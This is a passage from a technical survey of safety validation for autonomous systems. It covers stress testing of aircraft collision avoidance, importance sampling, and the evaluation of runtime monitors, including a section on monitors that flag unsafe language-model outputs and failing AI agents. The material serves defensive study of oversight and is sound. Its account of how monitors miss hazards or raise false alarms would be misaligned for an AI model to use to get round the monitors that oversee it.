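Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side with the same seeds and rewarded the tester when one system failed and the other did not:

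| | ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | TCAS fails, ACAS X does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| encounters searched | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| runs kept (ten per encounter) | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| runs with a near-collision | 28 | 39 |
| encounters they came from | 10 | 22 |

Runs from the same encounter tend to resemble each other, so comparing 10 with 22 is fairer than comparing 28 with 39. If the two systems were equally prone to such failures, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 5% of the time. Ordinary simulation gives much better evidence about the overall rates. Across 75 million simulated encounters, the near-collision rate was 3.6 per 10,000 with ACAS X and 4.4 per 10,000 with TCAS. Ordinary simulation can measure these rates because it starts with aircraft already near each other, much like starting the vehicle in a conflict.

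The side-by-side search is more useful for showing where the safer system does worse, which a lower average rate would not reveal. ACAS X alerts later than TCAS in some situations, which reduces unnecessary alerts but can leave too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast.

### Importance sampling

A tester can estimate the probability of a rare failure by simulating dangerous disturbances more often than they really occur, then weighting each failure to correct for the difference. If p(x) is the real probability of a disturbance x and q(x) is its probability in the simulation, called the proposal, each failure counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1.

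In one example, a serious collision happens only when a pedestrian speeds up and the sensors lose sight of the pedestrian, two independent events that each have probability 0.01. If the simulator raises each probability to 0.5, a quarter of the runs end in a serious collision. To correct for the raised probabilities, the estimate weights each collision by (0.01/0.5) × (0.01/0.5) = 0.0004, which gives the correct collision probability of 0.25 × 0.0004 = 0.0001. Reaching a relative standard error of 10% takes about 300 runs this way, instead of a million.

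The best proposal distribution would simulate only failures, in proportion to their real probabilities. Testers cannot specify it in advance because its formula includes the failure probability they want to estimate. Adaptive methods therefore start with a guess at the distribution and improve it as they find failures.

Long runs make this hard because a run's weight is the product of the weights of all its steps, and such products vary widely. If the steps are independent and the squared weight averages 1.1 per step, the squared weight of a 100-step run averages about 13,800. A few heavily weighted runs can then dominate the estimate.

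Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, train a neural network to choose the distribution of the next disturbance from the present state. They compared it with plain simulation, with the method of Corso and colleagues, and with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts the proposal towards the most dangerous runs found so far. Each method had ten trials of 50,000 runs on each of four simulated systems. The last four columns give the average error as a share of the true probability:

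| System | Failure probability | Steps | Plain | Cross-entropy | Corso and colleagues | Delecki and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| balancing a pendulum | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| car at a crosswalk | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| aircraft avoiding another | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 40 | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 200 | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

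Plain simulation did badly because 50,000 runs contain only one to three failures on average. The state-dependent proposal was clearly the most accurate, but its exact error is less certain than it appears in the table because the "true" probabilities are estimates from ten million plain runs. For the pendulum, those runs contain about 200 failures, so the reference value is uncertain by about 7%.

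The pendulum also shows how importance sampling can go wrong. The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, but the cross-entropy method learned to push it in only one direction. Its estimates were about half the true value, yet they varied so little from trial to trial that they would have looked precise. Adaptive stress testing may also settle on one kind of failure and miss others, but this does not bias a probability estimate because the method does not report one.

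Helal and Elvira (2026), in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, train several proposals at once and penalise similarity between them, so that together they cover more kinds of failure. A defensive mixture draws some of the runs from the real distribution so that no weight can become too large. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture to compute a high-confidence upper bound on the failure probability.

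A defensive mixture limits the damage from a missed failure type but is unlikely to find one. Suppose that half the vehicle's serious collisions have a second cause, with probability 0.00005 per conflict, which the learned proposal never produces. If 1,000 of a test's 10,000 runs come from the real distribution, the second cause appears in only about 5% of such tests. The other 95% give an estimate near 0.00005, half the true value. When the cause does appear, that one run has weight 10 and adds 0.001 to the estimate, ten times the true total. The estimate is therefore correct on average, but nearly every individual test gives a wrong value. Without further assumptions, the test can rule out only unseen failure types with a probability above 0.003, the zero-failure bound for the 1,000 runs from the real distribution.

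Researchers have mostly tested these methods on failures that are not extremely rare. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) estimated a probability of 0.004 on a small grid using 552 runs, compared with 19,306 for plain simulation. Its runs were longer, so it used about one-ninth as many simulated steps. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports accurate estimates for probabilities from 10⁻² down to 10⁻⁵. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies the approach to language models that make very few errors, and finds that the errors are concentrated in particular kinds of input.

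One practical reason to stop near 10⁻⁵ is that ten million plain simulation runs can check a failure probability of that size. Checking one of 10⁻⁹ would take a hundred billion runs, so anyone who uses such a small estimate has to trust that the method works as well there as it did on the easier tests.

### The curse of rarity

Rare failures also make it hard to train a controller or a tester. A neural network learns by gradient estimates, which indicate how to change its parameters to improve the result. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, consider a case in which only a small fraction ρ of the data is safety-critical. The rest contributes nothing to the gradient on average but still adds noise. They compare two estimates from the same data, one that uses everything and one that sets the ordinary data's contribution to zero. Both are right on average, but

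variance using everything ≥ (1/ρ) × variance using critical data only.

If one sample in a million is critical, leaving out the ordinary samples cuts the variance at least a millionfold. In the running example, about one step in 1,000 is a conflict, so the variance would fall at least a thousandfold.

The result assumes that ordinary and critical samples are equally noisy, which Liu and Feng consider most plausible early in training, and that ordinary samples contribute nothing on average. The second assumption holds for the four-state vehicle, which makes no choices while cruising. But a real car can slow down near a school before any child appears, which affects how many conflicts it gets into, so discarding all calm driving would remove the evidence that slowing down helps.

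Keeping only crashes would discard data needed to compare actions. Among recorded serious collisions, braking and swerving both look fatal every time, and braking can be seen to be five times safer only when the conflicts that ended well are included. Liu and Feng therefore count near misses as critical data. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about crash prediction and calls learning from crashes alone statistically inefficient.

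Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied this idea in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, training simulated background vehicles to challenge the car under test with rare but realistic manoeuvres. For this training, they removed the states that were not safety-critical from the MDP and connected the remaining ones. In the running example, this would reduce a million steps to about 1,000 consecutive conflicts. The background vehicles behave dangerously more often than real drivers do, so the method uses importance weights to correct the estimated crash rate.

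Feng and colleagues tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic, a method that Mcity, the University of Michigan's centre for such tests, calls mixed reality. They found that the trained traffic sped up the evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. If the same factors applied to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for road deaths, between 2,750 and 275,000 miles would be enough. But the speed-up is relative to driving in the simulated traffic at its normal level of danger. The estimate is unbiased with respect to that traffic model, so any error in the model carries over in full to the estimate.

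In a follow-up paper, *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) use the approach to predict how likely a failure is from the current state. Ordinary samples outnumbered critical ones by more than 10,000 to one in their data. At that ratio, a predictor that catches every critical sample but wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary ones raises about 100 false alarms for every correct one. They therefore remove the easy cases first, train a classifier on the harder ones, and refine it using only runs that end in failure. Their method outperformed standard ones on a simulated moon lander and a two-legged walking robot, both much simpler than traffic.

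### Training against rare disturbances

A tester that finds failures can also serve as the adversary in adversarial training. Many earlier methods disturbed the controller at every step. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* that danger on the road is concentrated in a few moments, and limit their adversary to five disturbances in a run of at most 30 steps. The adversary learns when a disturbance to the car's observations would do the most harm. The car learns to drive quickly and safely from equal shares of disturbed and undisturbed experience.

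They simulated a left turn across oncoming traffic, with 500 test runs for each trained controller. The collision rates were:

| Size of the disturbance | Wei and colleagues | Best of six other training methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0% | 0% |
| small | 3.7% | 31.8% |
| medium | 4.4% | 50.5% |
| large | 38.7% | 61.3% |

The improvement for small and medium disturbances is large, but the new controller also drives more slowly. In undisturbed traffic, it averaged 11.0 m/s, while the others averaged 12.6 to 13.0 m/s. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so slower driving alone may account for part of the gain. The comparison did not test any of the other controllers limited to the same speed.

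Constant disturbance during training appears to have been worse than sparse disturbance. A controller trained with constant disturbance, by one of the six other methods, collided in 18% of turns even when undisturbed. Wei and colleagues attribute this to its lack of experience with normal driving.

These results concern robustness to deliberately bad timing and provide little evidence about very rare failures in ordinary traffic. By the zero-failure bound, 500 turns without a collision show only that a controller's collision rate is below about 0.6% per turn. A rate near that limit would be far too high for a real car.

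### Where the simulator differs from the world

A search can find only failures that its disturbances can cause. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the sensors had no noise and the pilots followed every instruction perfectly after a fixed delay, five seconds for the first instruction and three for later ones. The search could not have found a near-collision caused by a bad radar reading or a pilot who ignored the advice. Likewise, a simulator without remote assistants could not have produced the wrong answer that sent a Waymo car past a school bus.

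Simplifications can also make a system look worse than it is. The aircraft simulator left out the early warnings that alert pilots to nearby traffic, so Lee and colleagues think some of the sudden manoeuvres it produced are even rarer in reality than in their model.

As with model checking, the result is also only as accurate as the input probabilities. In the running example, it could be a serious mistake to treat the pedestrian's burst of speed and the sensors' loss of sight as independent. A child who runs out from behind a parked truck is both fast and hard to see. If the two disturbances always occurred together, the probability would be 0.01 per conflict, a hundred times the estimate. Importance sampling would still return 0.0001 with a small reported error, because that error covers only sampling randomness.

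A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, Lee and colleagues found no near-collision, and they could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one.

Researchers usually answer these objections by calibrating the simulator against real data. The model that generated the two-aircraft encounters was built from many radar records covering the whole US airspace. CCAT, a transport research centre that helped fund the work of Feng and colleagues, describes sensors that record how cars and pedestrians move at intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites earlier work in which real driving data made virtual tests more realistic.

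Such data help most with common behaviour. By the formula for plain simulation, measuring a behaviour that occurs once in a million vehicle passages to within 10% takes 100 million passages. Recording that many would take nearly 14 years at an intersection with 20,000 vehicles a day, or about eight months at 20 such intersections. The latter is feasible, but the result would be an average over those intersections, and drivers elsewhere may behave differently.

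Putting a real car into virtual traffic removes the need to simulate its brakes, steering and software, but it helps less with perception. A real camera cannot record a virtual pedestrian, so engineers have to insert the pedestrian into the car's data. The test then leaves out the errors a real camera would have made, unless engineers simulate those too.

Some simulation results depend less than others on the simulator's accuracy. A wrong probability, like an error in the transition table, can change the estimated risk considerably without changing which action is safer. Comparing two controllers in the same simulator is therefore more reliable than trusting either one's estimated failure rate, provided that the errors affect both about equally. The usefulness of a single simulated failure depends even less on accuracy, because engineers can examine the run, judge whether it could really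 happen and repair the fault without knowing its exact probability. The aircraft developers set out to do this with the conflicting messages.

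## What experiments show about runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks a system while it operates and raises an alarm or triggers an intervention when something seems wrong. Unlike a shield with a proof, it needs no transition function. Many recent monitors are neural networks trained on examples of failure. Engineers can prove little about such a monitor in advance, so the evidence comes mostly from experiments.

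### How to score a monitor

The basic measures are the share of hazards the monitor misses, the share of safe situations in which it raises a false alarm, and how long before the harm it gives a warning. Papers often combine the first two into a number called AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

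These figures describe the monitor alone. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for the whole system. Let H₀ be the average harm without the monitor, H₁ the average harm with it, and H* the average harm if perception were perfect. Let M₀ and M₁ be the average progress on the task without and with the monitor. Then

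safety gain = H₀ − H₁

residual hazard = H₁ − H*

availability cost = M₀ − M₁.

In one of their tests, a simulated car had to brake for a pedestrian who stepped out from between parked cars. The researchers corrupted the camera images with smoke, sun flare and other faults in 53 runs. The monitor stopped the car when the contrast was too low or when detections were inconsistent from one frame to the next. They scored it in two ways:

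| What counts as harm | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| an error by the pedestrian detector | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| an accident | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor looks good as an error detector, catching three quarters of the errors with little downside. But it prevented only half the accidents and reduced driving time by 80%. Half the accidents here means about four of eight, so the true share prevented could be anywhere from 16% to 84%. The loss of driving time is large partly because a run ended as soon as the car stopped.

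Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, applied the three measures to real driving images, looking for stopped cars that an object detector had missed. A neural network monitor removed about 85% of the hazard but reduced availability by 77%. Their own monitor, built from readable rules, reduced availability by only 3% and had a safety gain of zero. They consider it effective because it reduced availability so little, but on these figures it prevented none of the hazardous misses.

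### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that a monitor in the running example catches 90% of conflicts and gives a false alarm on 1% of cruise steps. A million steps contain about 1,000 conflicts, which gives:

- correct alarms: 0.9 × 1,000 = 900
- false alarms: 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990
- share of alarms that are correct: 900 / (900 + 9,990) = 0.083

Only about 8% of the alarms are correct, even though the monitor is right in 99% of steps. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09% per step. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, credits Stefan Axelsson with pointing out this problem for network intrusion detection in 2000. According to Erbacher, most machine learning detectors still had false-alarm rates of around 1% two decades later.

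False alarms also add up over time. If they are independent, a rate of 1% per step means 63% of 100-step trips have at least one. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) makes the same point about monitors that check text for false statements. A typical text has about 120 tokens (words or parts of words), so keeping false alarms to 1% of texts requires a rate of about 0.01% per token.

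False alarms in neighbouring steps often have the same cause. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) therefore groups them into events and counts events per minute of driving. Its test data cover only 50 minutes, which is too short to measure a rate such as one false alarm per hour. Even with no false alarms in that time, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate would be 3.6 per hour.

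### Comparing an alarm with its absence

A correct alarm is useful only if acting on it improves the outcome. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured this on simulated robot arms. Two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, controlled the arms by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. Each model attempted 481 variants of simple handling tasks, with changes such as different lighting or objects. OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 and π0.5 failed 55.

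The researchers saved the complete state of the simulator and the controller every 8 or 10 steps. They could then run the same situation repeatedly from a saved state, with small random disturbances to the arm. In some of these branches the controller continued as normal. In others the arm first performed a scripted recovery move, in which it froze, put down anything it might be holding and pulled back before the controller resumed. They ran 128,340 branches, including tests with deliberately weakened controllers.

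A state counted as recoverable if a cautious estimate put the chance of finishing the task in the remaining time at 0.5 or more. Of OpenVLA-OFT's 66 failures, 14 had a state that was recoverable if the controller continued, and 33 had one that was recoverable with the recovery move. For π0.5, it was 25 of 55 either way. With the weakened controllers, the recovery move reduced the number of failures that had a recoverable state, in one case from 50 to 43 out of 51. Whether an alarm comes in time therefore depends on the response to the alarm as well as the robot's state.

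Stopping and starting over needs no branches, because the recorded run already contains what would have happened without the alarm. The researchers set the cost of a reset at 1 and the time for a typical successful run at 0.1. A failed run continues until it times out at step 220 and needs a reset anyway, so a correct alarm saves only the remaining time. A false alarm wastes a reset and requires a new attempt. The monitor reduces the expected cost if its false-alarm rate on successful runs is below

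f* = (p / (1 − p)) × q × c × (T − t) / (Δ + C).

Here p is the share of runs that fail, q the share of failures that trigger an alarm, c the cost per step, T the length of a failed run and t the average time of the alarm. C is the expected cost of completing a task without a monitor, and Δ is the cost of a reset minus the time saved on the interrupted run.

One monitor counted the steps since the arm last made progress. With OpenVLA-OFT, it raised an alarm in 88% of failures, at step 133 on average. Each correct alarm saved about 0.09 resets and each false alarm lost about 1.24, so the monitor would break even at a false-alarm rate (f*) of 1.0%. The researchers had tuned it for a rate of 5%, but on new runs the rate was 7.25%. Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would break even at a rate of only about 3%.

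The table lists the extra cost, measured in resets, per completed task compared with never intervening. The study does not report the π0.5 figure for steps since progress, but it follows from the study's other numbers.

| Monitor | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| steps since progress | 0.084 | 0.085 |
| abrupt changes in the commanded movement | 0.056 | 0.070 |
| neural network that reads the controller's internal activity | 0.499 | not tested |
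| disagreement among eight sampled actions | not tested | 0.024 |

Never intervening with OpenVLA-OFT led to a loss of 0.297 resets per task, which the first monitor raised by 28%. The neural network did worst because its false-alarm rate on new tasks averaged 26.5%. No monitor was shown to reduce the loss compared with never intervening, yet the monitors scored better on common measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons. Those measures can be misleading here because every failure was a timeout, so a score that only counted how long a run had lasted had a perfect AUROC.

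When the same alarms triggered the recovery move instead of a reset, the extra cost fell by a factor of between 3 and 13, but the results still did not establish a saving. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of the eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms in the test. The best of the other three saved 0.006 resets per task, with an interval from a saving of 0.020 to a loss of 0.014. Monitoring reduced cost in some tests with the weakened controllers. The largest saving was 0.043 resets, with a controller that failed in 34% of its runs.

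### When intervening helps

Experiments with software agents follow the same pattern. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, had a language model watch other models carry out tasks and interrupt them when it predicted failure. If an agent fails a share p of tasks on its own, and interventions rescue a share r of those failures but disrupt a share d of the successes, then

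change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d,

which is positive only if p > d / (r + d). Their predictor had an AUROC of 0.94, but its interventions lowered one agent's success rate on a question-answering test from 64% to about 38%. In a simulated household where another agent failed 89% of tasks, a pilot study gave r = 0.12 and d = 0.56. The threshold is then 82%, and interventions did help, raising success by 2.8 percentage points in the full test.

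The probability of failure does not determine whether intervening helps, because some failing runs cannot be saved. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed agents' tasks from the same point with different actions. When the predicted failure risk was above 0.7, handing over to an expert was best in 46% of cases and giving up was best in 48%. Training the controller on the results of intervening separated these two groups, but making the predicted probabilities more accurate did not. On 300 new tasks, this controller handed over less often than one that responded to failure risk (35% against 48%) and succeeded more often (45% against 37%).

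Monitoring is easier to justify when an unnecessary repair does little harm. In *CheckVLA* by Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), a monitor compares what a simulated kitchen robot sees with what its planned movements should produce, and an alarm makes the controller rewrite the rest of a short movement sequence. Replanning at fixed intervals succeeded in 27.6% of runs, while replanning about as often in response to alarms succeeded in 31.5%. Further changes to the repair and the robot's memory raised success to 36.1%. This fits the formulas above, since most runs were failing anyway and an unnecessary repair did little harm. Restarting a software agent can also do little harm. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a system that restarted unpromising runs and reduced the text its agents generated by 15% to 20%, with a false-alarm rate of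 5%.

### Language models and guaranteed false-alarm rates

In several of these studies, the false-alarm rate on new runs was higher than intended. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a method that guarantees a limit. A second model scores a language model's output as it appears, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold λ. To set λ, they take n outputs known to be safe, count the false alarms F(λ) that each threshold would cause, and choose the largest λ for which

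(F(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

The probability of a false alarm on a new safe output is at most ε, averaged over possible calibration sets. With 99 safe calibration outputs and ε = 0.05, the threshold may cause at most four false alarms among them. A stricter version uses an upper confidence limit, and its guarantee holds for all but a small, preset fraction of calibration sets. Both guarantees apply to an entire output, so the false-alarm risk does not accumulate with each step.

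The researchers tested the simple threshold on mathematical solutions by two models and on conversations in which people tried to obtain harmful answers. It stayed at its guaranteed false-alarm rate and was competitive with *E-valuator* (2025), a more complex method that accumulates statistical evidence at each step. On the mathematics, *E-valuator* caught more wrong solutions, but the simple threshold raised alarms earlier, about halfway through a solution. The choice of scoring model mattered more than the choice between these two methods. With a scorer trained for the task, the monitor caught nearly all harmful answers in one data set, but with a general-purpose scorer it caught fewer than 80% in another.

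Even with the guarantee, a large share of alarms can be false when most solutions are correct (the base-rate problem). Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the mathematics problems, so ε = 0.1 allows up to 90 false alarms per 1,000 problems. If the monitor caught all 100 wrong solutions, nearly half the alarms could still be false. Mistral-7B solved only 26%, so by the same calculation at most about 3% of the alarms would be false.

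Engineers can limit missed hazards in the same way, but a limit of 1% requires at least 99 examples of unsafe behaviour. In the running example, a vehicle that always brakes would take about a billion steps to produce that many serious collisions.

The guarantee also assumes that new outputs resemble the calibration data, and a monitor can fail quickly when they don't. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on recordings of real robot arms. The average AUROC of fixed monitors fell from 0.62 on the task they had learned to 0.54 after the robot switched to another task and a new version of its controller. Updating only the monitor's last layer after each run raised this to 0.66, which is still a weak basis for stopping a robot.

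### Learning alarms from human interventions

Robots that drive outdoors produce few recorded accidents because people usually take over first. Kang and Seo (2026), in *CUSP*, use these interventions as training labels. Since a person often recognises danger some seconds before acting, three annotators watched the recordings and marked when continuing first became unsafe. A neural network learned to predict this moment from camera images, the planned path and the robot's speed. Its risk score is converted to a value z_t that measures how far it lies above the level of normal driving, and the monitor accumulates the excess:

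C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + z_t − k).

It raises an alarm when C_t reaches a threshold. The constant k makes a brief spike fade, while a lasting rise accumulates.

Kang and Seo trained the monitor on 163 interventions and tested it on 142 more at five new sites. With a target of ten false alarms per hour, it detected 85 events, compared with 26 for the best of nine other methods. In 64 cases, its alarm came more than two seconds before the person took over. Training the same network on the moment of intervention instead of the earlier onset reduced the number of detected events to 34.

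About three quarters of the alarms were correct, but dangerous situations were very common, occurring once for every 1.4 minutes of normal driving. If they occurred once every ten hours, fewer than 1% of alarms would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates. The labels also record human judgement, and nobody knows how many of the 142 situations would have ended in an accident. The monitor did not act on its alarms, so the test did not measure whether it prevented harm.

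### Weighing interference against harm

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how disruptive an unnecessary intervention is and how severe the harm from a missed hazard would be. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of elevator doors, where failing to detect a person in the doorway is much worse than stopping unnecessarily, since passengers can nearly always take the stairs.

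All 262 failures in *RESCUE*, which tested simulated robot arms, were timeouts. Each one wasted time and required a reset, but none damaged anything or hurt anyone. The finding that monitoring was not worthwhile therefore cannot be applied to systems whose failures injure people.

Extending the formula to include harm shows that severe harm can justify many false alarms, but only if enough true alarms come early enough to prevent it. The extension assumes that each OpenVLA-OFT failure also causes damage equivalent to H resets, and that a share h of the alarms on failing runs come in time to prevent that damage. Everything else stays the same, including the 7.25% false-alarm rate. If all the alarms on failing runs came in time, the monitor would be worthwhile once H exceeded about 0.6. If only a tenth did, H would have to exceed about 32. If fewer than about 8% did, no amount of damage would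 justify the monitor, because each false alarm leads to a new attempt that may itself cause damage.

False alarms can also cause harm. For the vehicle whose sensors miss one conflict in 1,000, the misses cause 0.1 serious collisions per million steps, assuming as before that continuing into a conflict ends in a serious collision with probability 0.1. A monitor that catches 90% of these misses and makes the vehicle brake prevents about 0.09 serious collisions per million steps, but it also causes 9,990 unnecessary stops over the same number of steps. The monitor therefore increases the number of serious collisions if an unnecessary stop causes one with a probability above 0.09 / 9,990, or about nine in a million.

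If unnecessary stops cause only minor collisions, the monitor's benefit again depends on the weight w from the severity function. With w = 100, the monitor lowers expected severity if fewer than one in 1,110 unnecessary stops causes a minor collision. With w = 10, the limit is one in 11,100.

Both limits assume that the monitor catches the conflicts the sensors miss as reliably as it catches any others. If the monitor relies on the same camera, it may catch only 10% of those missed conflicts, and the permissible risk of a serious collision per unnecessary stop then falls to one in a million.

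## Case reports from aircraft collision avoidance

Airliners have carried a runtime monitor to prevent mid-air collisions for decades. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and issues two levels of alert. A traffic advisory warns the pilots that another aircraft is close. A resolution advisory is a command to climb or descend, and pilots learn to obey it immediately.

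*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) puts the rate of mid-air collisions for jet transports at about one per 100 million flight hours. By the zero-failure bound, a new system would need 300 million hours without a collision to show that it was no worse. Its designers therefore have to rely on models, simulations and the few cases in which something went wrong or nearly did.

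### From an MDP to a lookup table

The TCAS logic consists of rules that engineers wrote by hand and refined over decades, which makes it hard to revise. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, computed the logic from an MDP instead. Their work led to TCAS's successor, ACAS X, which has versions for different kinds of aircraft. In their basic model, the state consists of:

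- the other aircraft's altitude relative to one's own, from −1,000 to 1,000 feet in steps of 100
- the vertical speeds of both aircraft, each from −2,500 to 2,500 feet per minute in steps of 250
- the time until the aircraft are closest horizontally, from 0 to 40 seconds
- the advisory in force and the time until the pilot responds to it, with 23 possible values

The model has 21 × 21 × 21 × 41 × 23 states, or about 8.7 million. Once a second, the system can either stay silent or command a climb or descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute. It can later reverse the command or strengthen it to 2,500 feet per minute. The modelled pilot responds to a first command after exactly five seconds, accelerating at a quarter of gravity, and to later commands after three seconds, accelerating at a third of gravity.

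At all other times, both aircraft accelerate up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared. The next state usually falls between grid points, so the model divides its probability among the nearest ones. For example, an altitude difference of 130 feet counts as 100 feet with weight 0.7 and as 200 feet with weight 0.3.

The severity function assigns a cost to each event:

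| Event | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| near-collision | 1 |
| first alert | 0.01 |
| reversing a command | 0.01 |
| strengthening a command | 0.009 |
| each second without an advisory | −0.0001 |

The penalty for one near-collision equals the penalty for 100 alerts, so an alert is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a near-collision by more than roughly one percentage point. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos say they chose these penalties "somewhat arbitrarily", and suggest adjusting them after seeing how the resulting logic behaves in simulation.

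Dynamic programming then works backwards, as in the recursion for the reachability probability, but with costs:

J_k(s) = min over a of [C(s, a) + Σ_{s'} T(s' | s, a) J_{k−1}(s')], with J₀(s) = 0.

Here C(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a in state s, and J_k(s) is the lowest expected total cost over k steps. The calculation took less than a minute on one processor core and produced a 263-megabyte table with the expected cost of each advisory in each state. In flight, the system looks up these costs and issues the advisory with the lowest expected cost. At one point in a simulated encounter, the expected cost was 0.012 for a descent, 0.013 for no advisory and 0.020 for a climb, so the system commanded a descent. The aircraft passed 396 feet apart vertically, compared with 94 feet when TCAS handled the same encounter.

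The table reflects the model's assumptions closely. It contains no first alerts for the last five seconds before the aircraft meet, because the modelled pilot could not respond in time, though a real pilot might respond sooner. When the aircraft are at nearly the same altitude and still far apart, the logic waits until it is clearer which one will pass above the other.

### Turning, noisy sensors and real pilots

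Real aircraft also turn, and adding horizontal motion to the grid would have required a table of more than a terabyte. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos avoided this by assuming that climb and descend commands do not affect horizontal motion. They calculated separately the probability D_k that the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally in k seconds, and combined it with the vertical costs:

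J(s, a) = Σ_k D_k(horizontal state) × J_k(vertical state, a),

with one more term for the case in which the aircraft do not come that close within the time limit. The two smaller tables take up about 500 megabytes.

Sensor noise turns the problem into a POMDP. The system keeps a belief b(s) and chooses the advisory with the lowest average cost, Σ_s b(s) J(s, a). Suppose there is a 60% chance that the other aircraft will pass safely and a 40% chance that it is on a course where staying silent has an expected cost of 0.1. Staying silent then has an average cost of 0.04, while an alert that removes the danger has a cost of 0.01, so the system alerts. A system that considered only the most likely state would stay silent. The averaging method assumes that all uncertainty will disappear at the next step, so it can undervalue actions that would help the system learn the true state.

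Pilots are harder to model than sensors. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, warn that safety can suffer when pilots respond differently from the model. The 2011 report compares two models in which the pilot responds to a first command with probability 1/6 each second and to a later one with probability 1/4. Until the pilot responds to a new command, the pilot stops following the old one in the first model and keeps following it in the second.

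This difference changes the best advisory. In the example plotted in the report, both aircraft are level and the pilot has begun to obey a descend command. The logic computed from the first model never strengthens the command, because that would most likely interrupt the descent. With the second model, strengthening is best in some states. The pilot's habits are part of the interference function, and engineers can learn them only by observing pilots.

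### Simulated results against TCAS

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos compared the computed logic with TCAS in three sets of a million simulated encounters each. The results were:

| Encounters | Near-collisions, computed logic | Near-collisions, TCAS | Encounters with an alert, computed logic | Encounters with an alert, TCAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| head-on, no turning | 3 | 169 | 69% | 99% |
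| three-dimensional, random accelerations | 2 | 101 | 54% | 99% |
| based on nine months of radar recordings | 875 | 11,300 | 93% | 93% |

The computed logic also reversed its commands much less often. In the three-dimensional encounters, it did so 1,242 times, compared with 193,582 for TCAS.

In the first two rows, TCAS had about 50 times as many near-collisions as the computed logic. The ratio is uncertain because the computed logic had so few, and in the second row it could be anywhere from about 14 to 400. More importantly, these aircraft moved as the MDP assumed, which favours logic computed from that MDP. The radar-based encounters are a better test because their motion model has a different structure. For these, the researchers used the logic computed for head-on encounters, and the ratio fell to 13 with the best of the noise settings they tried.

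They also computed a robust version that minimises the worst-case cost over three levels of random acceleration, as in a robust MDP. In the radar-based encounters, it reduced near-collisions to 295 per million but raised the alert rate to 96%. With the cost of an alert ten times as high, it had 2,900 near-collisions per million and an alert rate of 83%, both better than TCAS.

Later figures for ACAS X show a much smaller gain in safety. The US NTSB's final report on a January 2025 collision, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), cites FAA studies that found ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, improved safety by 20% and reduced alerts by 65%.

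The later tests used different encounters and software from those of 2011, so the two sets of figures do not measure the same thing. The 2011 tests placed aircraft on courses that often led to a near-collision, with perfect sensors and pilots who responded exactly as modelled. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos warned that these simple encounters were a stress test, not an estimate of performance in real airspace. The later figures are a better guide to what airlines can expect, and they suggest that the main benefit may be fewer alerts.

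### Proofs about the advisories

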